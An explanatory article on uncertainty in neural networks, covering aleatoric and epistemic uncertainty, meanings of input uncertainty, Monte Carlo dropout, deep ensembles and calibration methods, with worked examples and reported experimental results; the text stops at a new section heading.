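# Input Uncertainty, Model Uncertainty and Self-Evaluation Scores in Neural Networks

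## Where a neural network's uncertainty comes from

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction, such as the name of the object in it. Training fits the function to examples by adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its predictions mostly match. A network that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on a particular input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83 per cent certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88 per cent.

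Uncertainty estimation tries to measure how far each prediction can be trusted. Bayesian methods treat the network's parameters as uncertain and measure how much the prediction varies across their plausible values. Other methods look for signs of error in the outputs or internal workings of a single trained network. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) proposed a method of this second kind in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* and suggested in passing that it could be combined with models of uncertainty in the input and in the network. Whether that works depends on what each method measures, and the terminology for describing this is somewhat muddled.

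### Weights, features, softmax, loss and gradient

The network's adjustable numbers are called weights and are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The intermediate results are called features. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

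Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example just given, the loss is 0.41 if the first class was correct and 2.41 if the third was. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but we can still compute a gradient for a new input, and some of the scores discussed below use this gradient.

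In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) illustrate training with a detector whose sensors record energy deposits. A simulator supplies examples labelled "electron" or "proton", and training minimises the average loss over them. They also show that in a two-class problem, the function with the lowest possible expected cross-entropy loss outputs the true probability of the class given the input. So if half of all particles that leave a certain pattern are electrons, the ideal output for that pattern is 0.5. An uncertain softmax output can therefore be correct when the input does not determine the class.

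### Randomness and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the main distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put the odds at fifty-fifty both times. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more examples of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could in principle reduce it. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), the terms entered machine learning only in the 2010s, from earlier work on uncertainty in modelling. Kendall and Gal applied the distinction to image tasks in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer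 Vision?* (2017), with sensor noise as an example of aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance about the network's weights as epistemic uncertainty.

Uncertainty can be classed as aleatoric or epistemic only once the inputs, the possible answers and the family of models are fixed. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area will have different outcomes, and data on more houses would not change that, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Adding location as a third input removes much of it. But as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, a model with more inputs needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty goes up.

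The phrase "model uncertainty" has more than one meaning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for doubt about which family of models is right (straight lines or curves, for example), and use "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about which member of the family is best. Kendall and Gal, like most people who work on neural networks, use "model uncertainty" for doubt about the weights, which is what it means from here on. Doubt about the weights is only part of epistemic uncertainty. A network can also be the wrong kind of model, or receive inputs unlike anything in its training data, and a calculation that assumes the model is right may not account for either problem.

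### Three meanings of "input uncertainty"

Authors use "input uncertainty" for noise in the measured input, for ambiguity about the right answer, and for how sensitive the network's answer is to small changes in the input. Any one of these can occur without the others.

Measurement noise leaves some doubt about a network's answer even when the weights are perfect, because the true input is unknown. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, write the observed input as x = ζ + ε, where ζ is the true value and ε is random noise from the instrument. The user wants the network's answer for ζ but can only feed in x. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs* (2023) gives "input uncertainty" as another name for such measurement errors and lists them among the common sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Unlike with most other sources,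 the maker of the instrument may be able to state the size of these errors in advance.

An input can be ambiguous without being noisy. A sharp scan of a handwritten digit can lie halfway between a 1 and a 7. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks a chatbot when "the team" won "the championship". The text is uncorrupted, but the question has many readings, and they count this as uncertainty in the input. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) use "input uncertainty" in both a narrow and a broad sense. Their experiments concern noise of known size, while their introduction gives the term as a synonym for aleatoric uncertainty in general.

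Sensitivity is a property of the trained network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a classifier correctly marked as negative until someone changed one "this" to "that". Neither version was noisy or ambiguous. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, study which outputs a network can produce when random noise alters its input. They call this safety "in the presence of input uncertainty", a phrase that does not separate the noise from the network's sensitivity to it. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, study a closely related property, which they call robustness. Their measure suggests an upper bound, with high probability, on a network's mean squared error for a given disturbance of the inputs. Oberdiek and colleagues mention combining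 their scores with "input uncertainty" and cite ODIN as an example, a detection method that involves no sensor noise but deliberately alters the input slightly before reading the softmax.

If the noise in an input is small and has standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the output is roughly σ times the slope of the network at that input. For example, if a sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the network's slope is 3, the output has a standard deviation of about 0.3. The estimate is zero if the reading is exact or the slope is zero. It does not include uncertainty from ambiguous labels.

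Sensitivity can still be a clue to ambiguity, and Chen and colleagues use it that way. They make small mechanical edits to a question, such as swapping in a synonym or expanding "who's" to "who is", and measure how much the language model's answers vary. They avoid having another language model paraphrase the question, because a paraphrase tends to keep only one reading, which removes the ambiguity they want to measure.

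### What makes an estimate Bayesian

Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. Usually many other settings would have fitted the examples about as well, and they would give different answers on some new inputs. A Bayesian treatment keeps all of them, in proportion to their plausibility. Write θ for the weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule is then

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

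The prior p(θ) is the plausibility of a setting before any data, often a bell curve around zero. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed labels under that setting. The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior. To predict the answer y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

A Bayesian estimate uses a distribution over weights and averages over it when predicting. Ordinary training is closer to this than it looks. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, recall the standard result that minimising a loss with a penalty on large weights amounts to finding the peak of a posterior. Ordinary training keeps this peak but discards the posterior's width, which contains the information about model uncertainty.

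No one can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, because p(D) requires a sum over every possible setting of the weights. Two popular substitutes are Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times with random units switched off and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting points. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich note that ensembles are "not inherently Bayesian", since nobody specifies a prior for them or computes a posterior. People still treat the members as if they were draws from a posterior, and the formulas in the next part apply to them unchanged.

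Modelling noise on the input is a separate decision from putting a distribution over the weights. One can keep a single network with fixed weights, run it on a hundred noisy copies of a reading and look at the spread of the outputs. One can also put a posterior on the weights and treat every input as exact, as many Bayesian networks do. Martin and Elster model the input noise and also put a posterior on the weights. They cite earlier non-Bayesian work that fitted networks to noisy inputs without quantifying uncertainty.

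### Splitting the total

Averaging over networks produces one set of probabilities, which doesn't show where the uncertainty came from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example is again a coin. The probability of heads is one half if the coin is known to be fair, and the averaged probability is also one half if nothing is known about its bias.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two ways to recover the difference. One uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The decomposition reads

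H(average prediction) = average of H(individual predictions) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, since fixing the weights removes all doubt about their values. The remaining part is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the right answer. This part is zero if every plausible network makes the same prediction, because the answer then can't help to distinguish between them.

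The other decomposition uses variance. For a single class, let p be the probability that one particular network assigns to it. Then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across networks

and again the first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose there are two classes and just two networks, equally likely to be right.

| Outputs of the two networks | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
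|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.2401 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows, so the total uncertainty is the same, 0.693 nats. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum for two classes. In the upper row, all of it is aleatoric. In the lower row, each network is nearly certain by itself, with an entropy of only 0.056 nats, and the other 0.637 nats come from disagreement between the networks. Heiss and colleagues compare the upper row to several doctors who all find a case too unclear to diagnose, and the lower row to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

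A coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, has 0.5 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.193 nats of epistemic uncertainty under the entropy version. The epistemic figure may seem low for complete ignorance of the bias, which is one reason some researchers object to this version.

The variance version also works when the answer is a number, and input noise can then be a separate term. Martin and Elster split the variance of the network's answer into a part from the weights and a part from not knowing the true input. Suppose a toy network has one weight, f(ζ) = θζ, the posterior for θ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sensor indicates an input of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The weight then contributes a variance of about 0.09 and the input noise 0.16. More training data would push the 0.09 towards zero, but reducing the 0.16 would require a better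 sensor. If the goal is to predict a future noisy measurement of the answer, the noise on that measurement adds a further term. Martin and Elster argue for leaving it out when the goal is the true value.

Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split is useful for deciding which data to collect next. On three small artificial problems, they chose new points by either total uncertainty or the epistemic part alone for 150 rounds, then scored the resulting models by the log-likelihood of test data (higher is better). Choosing by the epistemic part gave −1.79 against −1.92 on a problem where the noise varied from place to place, and 1.18 against 0.57 on a simulated dynamical system. The two methods scored about the same on the remaining problem because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together there. Choosing by the epistemic part did better on the other two because choosing by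 total uncertainty leads to more sampling in noisy regions where there is nothing more to learn.

### Scores from a single network, and how to grade them

All of these splits need several networks, or several runs of a randomised one. A self-evaluation score is a number computed from one trained network and used to judge whether that network's prediction is right. The simplest is the largest softmax probability. Others are the entropy of the softmax output, the distance between an input's features and those of the training examples, and the size of the gradient.

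The term "self-evaluation score" describes how a score is computed but doesn't specify which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Softmax entropy is a self-evaluation score, and according to Hüllermeier and Waegeman it estimates aleatoric uncertainty, because an ordinary network gives probabilities but no indication of how well-founded they are. It is much less clear which kind of uncertainty a gradient score reflects.

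The standard measure of such scores is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a higher score is meant to signal a wrong prediction, a detector can flag every prediction that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of wrong predictions it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct predictions it flags. Plotting the first rate against the second as the threshold falls gives the curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher score than a random correct one, with ties counting half, so it is 0.5 for chance performance and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if two wrong predictions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then the wrong prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

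The same grade works for any yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues used it to measure how well methods detect ambiguous questions. Their rule-based edits averaged 0.62 to 0.64 across four sets of questions, depending on the language model, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best existing method. This suggests that sensitivity to rewording carries some information about ambiguity, but not much.

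AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. Among predictions a well-calibrated model makes with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent should be right. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a model makes 100 predictions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the error is 0.10.

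A network can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC for errors, or the reverse. A network that is right 80 per cent of the time and assigns 80 per cent confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions. Halving every confidence value of a well-calibrated network ruins its calibration without changing its AUROC. Heiss and colleagues add that good calibration over a whole dataset can hide overconfidence far from the training data and underconfidence close to it.

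### More information, or a different source?

A common way to test a new score is to add it to the inputs of a meta-classifier, a small second model that uses the existing scores to predict whether the main network is right. If the meta-classifier's AUROC on fresh data goes up, the new score is complementary, meaning it adds information about errors that the existing scores don't provide.

An improvement from adding the score does not show that it measures a source of uncertainty the others had missed, because two imperfect estimates of the same thing also do better together than either does alone. A failure to improve does not show that the score measures nothing new, either. A score could track model uncertainty perfectly and still add nothing if the test inputs resemble the training data so closely that model uncertainty is small and nearly equal for all of them.

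A popular test of epistemic scores is whether they detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the training data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) argue that passing this test does not establish that the epistemic estimate is correct, and that a perfect estimate can fail it. This hardly matters if the score is used only for detection, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the score measures. They also note that the field has no universally accepted definition of epistemic uncertainty against which to check such a claim.

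To create problems where they could compute the correct posterior, they took 13 real datasets, kept the inputs and replaced the targets with values generated from known families of random functions. They then compared 17 methods with that posterior. Most of the methods tracked the spread of the posterior more closely than they tracked the expected error of the predictor in use. Spread doesn't include bias, so several networks that are all too simple for the task can make nearly the same predictions and all be wrong.

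When the posterior is unknown, a researcher can still change the training data and check how the aleatoric and epistemic estimates respond. Randomly changing some of the labels should raise the aleatoric estimate, and adding training examples should lower the epistemic estimate. An experiment that reports only how well a score detects errors does not show whether the estimates respond this way.

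## Random weights and learned noise in vision networks

In 2017 Kendall and Gal ran this kind of check on networks that label or measure every pixel of a photograph. They estimated model uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, and aleatoric uncertainty by having the network output a variance with each prediction. They then varied the amount of training data and tested the networks on unfamiliar kinds of photographs.

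### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training examples. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) traces it to a 2012 paper by Hinton and co-workers. At each training step, every unit has a probability p of outputting zero, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. After training, all units stay on, and the network multiplies their outputs by 1 − p to compensate.

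Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on when the network makes predictions. The procedure for one input is:

1. Choose at random which units to switch off.
2. Run the network and record its output.
3. Repeat with a fresh random choice each time, for T runs in all.
4. Take the average output as the prediction and the variance of the outputs as the model uncertainty.

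In one demonstration, they gradually rotated a handwritten 1 and fed 12 images of it to a digit classifier. It labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For images in the middle, the softmax outputs of 100 runs were scattered over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single run could have returned a confident "5" without revealing this variation.

### The case for calling it Bayesian

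The argument relies on variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(θ) and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ | D) when θ comes from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = −average of log p(D | θ) + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(D)

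We can't compute the last term, but it doesn't depend on q, so we can ignore it and minimise the other two.

Gal and Ghahramani's q is a distribution over weight matrices, one per layer, with columns randomly set to zero. Zeroing a column is equivalent to switching off the unit that feeds it, so drawing weights from q is identical to performing dropout, as *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) also points out. Estimating the first term with one random draw per training example gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The second term is approximately a penalty on large weights, which most people add anyway. On this argument, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and a suitable weight penalty has already fitted an approximate posterior, and running the network with dropout on draws a sample from that posterior.

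The original derivation was for a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts probabilities on functions directly, but it carries over to networks with a prior on their weights. Gal and Ghahramani also compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, and dropout had the highest test log-likelihood on all ten. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but weaker evidence that q resembles the posterior, since a poor approximation can still predict well.

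### Learning the noise level

Dropout alone gives no estimate of how noisy the answers are. For that, Kendall and Gal gave the network a second output, a variance σ² that depends on the input. Suppose the true answer y follows a bell curve around the prediction f with variance σ². The negative logarithm of the probability density of y is then, apart from a constant,

loss = (y − f)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

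The first term divides the squared error by the predicted variance, and the second penalizes large predicted variances. The table gives the loss for a large error and a small one.

| Predicted variance σ² | Loss if the error is 3 | Loss if the error is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 447.70 | −1.80 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.005 |
| 9 | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.30 |

With an error of 3, raising the variance from 1 to 9 cuts the first term from 4.5 to 0.5 and adds 1.1 through the logarithm, so the loss falls by 2.9. With an error of 0.1, the same change adds 1.1 and barely reduces the first term, so the loss rises. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. Since the network doesn't have access to its error on a new input, it can at best learn which kinds of input usually produce large errors. It learns this without uncertainty labels.

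A large predicted variance also reduces an example's influence on training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction is the error divided by σ², so an error of 3 gives a gradient of 3 when σ² is 1 and 0.33 when σ² is 9. Kendall and Gal call this "learned loss attenuation" and regard it as protection against bad labels. In their depth experiments, they replaced the squared error in the loss with the absolute error because it usually worked better.

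For classification, the network predicts a mean and a variance for each class score before the softmax. Training draws noisy scores from normal distributions with these means and variances, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the probabilities. If there are two classes and the first leads by 4 points, its probability without noise is 0.98, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.02 if the first class is correct and 4.02 if the second is. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 in the lead lowers the averaged probability to about 0.77, which reduces the loss for a wrong prediction to 1.49 but raises the loss for a correct one to 0.26.

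The learned variance can be combined with dropout by simple addition. Suppose three dropout runs estimate the distance to a wall as 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 metres, with predicted variances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The variance of the three distances, 0.107, is the epistemic part, and the average predicted variance, 0.25, is the aleatoric part, giving a total of 0.357. The aleatoric part combines sensor noise, ambiguity and anything else that makes answers scatter. Noise of a size known in advance needs a different treatment, described in the next section.

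### Small gains in accuracy

Kendall and Gal tested the method on two tasks. The first was semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. They used CamVid, which has 11 classes and 367 training and 233 test images of streets, and NYUv2, which has 40 classes and 1,449 images of indoor scenes. The second task was to estimate the distance to every pixel from a single photograph. For this they used NYUv2 again and Make3D, an outdoor dataset with 400 training and 134 test images whose distances came from a laser scanner. Their main network had a dropout rate of 0.2, and they ran the network 50 times per image.

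The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region of a class divided by the number in either. Better predictions have a higher IoU or lower values of the two depth errors.

| Model | CamVid IoU (%) | NYUv2 IoU (%) | Make3D relative error | Make3D root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 3.92 |
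| With learned variance | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| With dropout sampling | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| With both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 4.08 |

The learned variance improved segmentation more than dropout sampling did, and combining the two improved it most, although the gains were under one percentage point. On Make3D, the combination had a lower relative error than the baseline but a higher root-mean-square error. Kendall and Gal conclude that modeling aleatoric uncertainty matters more with large datasets, because the data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. But these figures measure prediction accuracy, which the learned variance could improve by making training less sensitive to bad examples, even if it estimates the noise poorly.

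Kendall and Gal also ranked pixels by uncertainty and measured precision as they discarded the most uncertain ones. Precision improved steadily with both kinds of uncertainty, so both carried information about errors. But the two curves were almost the same. They suggest that when a model includes only one kind of uncertainty, that kind makes up for the missing one.

Learned variance did much worse in a newer experiment. In *HybridFlow*, Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) trained a recent depth network on 795 images from NYUv2. Its mean squared error was 0.057 in its ordinary form and 0.129 with dropout and the learned-variance loss. Part of the gap may be due to the change of loss, since they trained their own method's predictor with losses designed for depth images. They also cite a criticism by Seitzer and co-authors (2022) that the learned-variance loss is appropriate only if all the error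 comes from noise. When the network fits some examples badly, it can predict a high variance for them, which weakens the gradient, so training does less to improve the fit. The predicted noise then includes error caused by the poor fit. HybridFlow avoids this by estimating the noise with a separate model, and its error was 0.058.

### More data and unfamiliar data

In their most direct test of what the two estimates measure, Kendall and Gal trained networks on a quarter, half and all of each dataset. They then ran the networks trained on outdoor scenes on the indoor images of NYUv2. The table reports uncertainty averaged over all pixels. Depth and segmentation use different units, so the numbers are comparable only within a task.

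| Task and training data | Test images | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, ¼ of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth, ½ of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Depth, all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth, ¼ of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth, all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Segmentation, ¼ of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Segmentation, ½ of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
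| Segmentation, all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Segmentation, ¼ of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Segmentation, all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

With four times as much data, epistemic uncertainty fell by 64 per cent on Make3D and 31 per cent on CamVid, and aleatoric uncertainty ended up close to where it started. The definitions predict both results. For the segmentation network trained on all the data, epistemic uncertainty was almost nine times as high on the indoor images as on CamVid, and for the corresponding depth network it was 1.75 times as high on the indoor images as on Make3D.

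Kendall and Gal also say that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images. That holds for depth but not for segmentation, where aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The increase isn't very surprising, because training doesn't constrain the noise estimate for images unlike the training data. The two estimates were therefore only partly separated even here. Tests of this separation on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are described below.

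Epistemic uncertainty also depends heavily on the network. The depth network trained on a quarter of Make3D had higher uncertainty on familiar scenes (7.73) than the network trained on all of it had on unfamiliar indoor scenes (4.87), so a threshold for spotting unfamiliar images would have to be set separately for each network.

The network took 150 milliseconds to process an image of 640 by 480 pixels. The learned variance added almost nothing to that time, but the 50 dropout runs used to estimate epistemic uncertainty often took 50 times as long. Kendall and Gal called a real-time method for epistemic uncertainty an important goal for future research.

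### Does dropout sample from a posterior?

A toy network shows why many researchers doubt that Monte Carlo dropout measures model uncertainty. Suppose the data lie exactly on the line y = 2x, and the network has one weight and one unit, which dropout switches off 20 per cent of the time. Training with squared error sets the weight to 2. At x = 1, Monte Carlo dropout then gives 2 in 80 per cent of runs and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.8 whether there were ten training examples or ten million. A posterior would narrow around the right weight as the number of examples grew.

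Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this sort. Repeating every training example many times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because dropout training minimises an average loss, which copying the data doesn't affect. They admit that the case is "somewhat contrived". The result is compatible with the fall in uncertainty that Kendall and Gal found at a fixed dropout rate, because new photographs, unlike copies, can change the trained weights.

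In the toy network, the standard deviation is also proportional to the prediction, and at x = 10 it is 8. Verdoja, Lundell and Kyrki (2018) had this problem in *Deep Network Uncertainty Maps for Indoor Navigation*, with a network that estimates a robot's distance from obstacles. The dropout variance depended so strongly on the predicted distance that they gave up on the method for this task.

Other objections concern the shape of the distribution. In a network with two weights, each of which dropout can remove, q consists of just four points, one for each combination of on and off. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) calls these separate peaks a "design artefact", since they appear whatever the data look like. The KL divergence from q to a normal posterior also isn't properly defined, because such a posterior spreads its probability smoothly and gives isolated points a probability of zero. Hron,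 Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point this out in *Variational Bayesian dropout* and propose a modified divergence to repair the original argument, which Ghahramani had co-written.

Defenders mainly reply that the dropout rate should not be fixed in advance. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) treat it as part of q, fitted to the data like the weights, and say that it should go to zero as the data become unlimited. Their method replaces the on-off switches with values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate. They tested it on points from the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached the correct value of 1. The fitted dropout rates started near 0.5 and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, still well above zero even with 10,000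 points from a straight line.

Fitting the dropout rate is a reasonable answer to the complaint that dropout ignores the amount of data. It is less clear that this helps dropout account for where the data are, because one rate per layer applies to every input. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a wavy curve from 15, 50 or 150 points, with no data in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a small Bayesian network whose posterior they sampled directly both became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network, with a fixed rate of 0.15, was about equally uncertain everywhere. Gal and Ghahramani had earlier extrapolated carbon dioxide measurements and found that dropout uncertainty grew beyond the data with one common nonlinear function but stayed bounded with another. How dropout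 uncertainty behaves away from the data therefore seems to depend a lot on the network and the problem, which is a drawback in a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Djupskås and colleagues also found a remedy, though it requires a lot of computation. When they trained several dropout networks from different random starting points and pooled the predictions, the uncertainty did widen where data were missing. The networks' predictions were similar near the training points and differed elsewhere.

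### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, had already proposed using such disagreement without dropout. They train several networks, five by default, on the same full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. Each network outputs class probabilities or, for regression, a mean and a learned variance. The ensemble averages the predictions, and the total variance splits as in the example with the wall, with networks in place of dropout runs. They also train on inputs altered slightly to increase the loss, but treat this step as optional.

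They compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout by training on handwritten digits and testing on images of letters. No digit label is right for a letter, so a good model should spread its probability over many classes. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the entropy of its predictions much faster than adding runs did for dropout, which still gave some letters a digit label with near certainty. The networks in the ensemble agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. On ImageNet, where they tested only ensembles, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2 to 19.1 per cent, but adding five more reduced it only to 18.7 per cent.

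On regression problems, the ensembles had a better log-likelihood than dropout on most datasets, in some cases by a wide margin. The comparison is not quite fair, because the dropout results came from Gal and Ghahramani, who assumed the same noise level for every input, whereas each network in the ensemble learned a variance that could change from input to input. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the loss. In Van Katwyk and Bergen's depth experiment, an ensemble of five networks with the learned-variance loss did worse than a single dropout network, with a mean squared error of 0.166 compared with 0.129. They attribute this to members that got stuck at poor solutions, which they kept in the ensemble.

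Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian because it lacks a prior and because it combines models differently. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and uses the data to find it, while an ensemble weights its models equally however much data there is. Suppose the only candidates are a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that does so 70 per cent of the time, and 10,000 tosses give 5,200 heads. The posterior puts practically all its weight on 70 per cent, but an equal average of the two candidates gives 50 per cent, which is much closer to the truth. Equal weights can therefore be an advantage when every candidate is wrong.

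Heiss and colleagues take the opposing view that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian prediction, with its members standing in for draws from the posterior. Osband and colleagues try to bring ensembles closer to the Bayesian ideal. They object that ensembles whose members differ only through resampling of the data have no other source of uncertainty, whereas a Bayesian also has a prior. They therefore add a second network with fixed random weights to each member. The trainable network learns to cancel the random one where there are training examples, but elsewhere the members' predictions differ because their random networks differ.

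When an ensemble is used, whether its networks disagree by the right amount matters more than what the disagreement is called, and there is little reason to expect the amount to be right. Heiss and colleagues note that it depends on the learning rate, the weight penalty, the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and whether each network sees all the data. People choose these settings for accuracy, usually without checking how they affect the disagreement.

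### Rescaling the two parts

A standard way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by the same number, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, and one below 1 raises it. Temperature scaling can't help an ensemble that overestimates the noise and underestimates model uncertainty, because the two errors need opposite corrections.

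JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, uses two numbers. Let fₘ be the class scores of network m and f̄ the average over all networks. JUCAL replaces fₘ with

[f̄ + c₂ (fₘ − f̄)] / c₁

then applies the softmax and averages the probabilities. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature and mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks the disagreement between the networks. JUCAL picks the pair that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out examples, and it needs only the outputs of the trained networks.

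For example, if two networks both put the first of two classes ahead by 2 points on one input, its probability is 0.88. If the leads are 1 and 3 points on another input, the averaged probability is 0.84, so the disagreement barely lowers it. With c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 3, the probability rises to 0.92 on the first input and falls to 0.61 on the second, which no single temperature could do.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of large language models fine-tuned for six text classification tasks. It reduced the loss by up to 15 per cent compared with existing calibration methods. A JUCAL ensemble of five could do better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50, with much less computation. But the loss used to choose the constants depends only on the final averaged probabilities, so a lower loss doesn't prove that each part of the uncertainty estimate is correct. If the held-out examples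 resemble the training data, they also contain little evidence about how much the networks should disagree on very different inputs.

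## Sensor noise passed through a network with random weights

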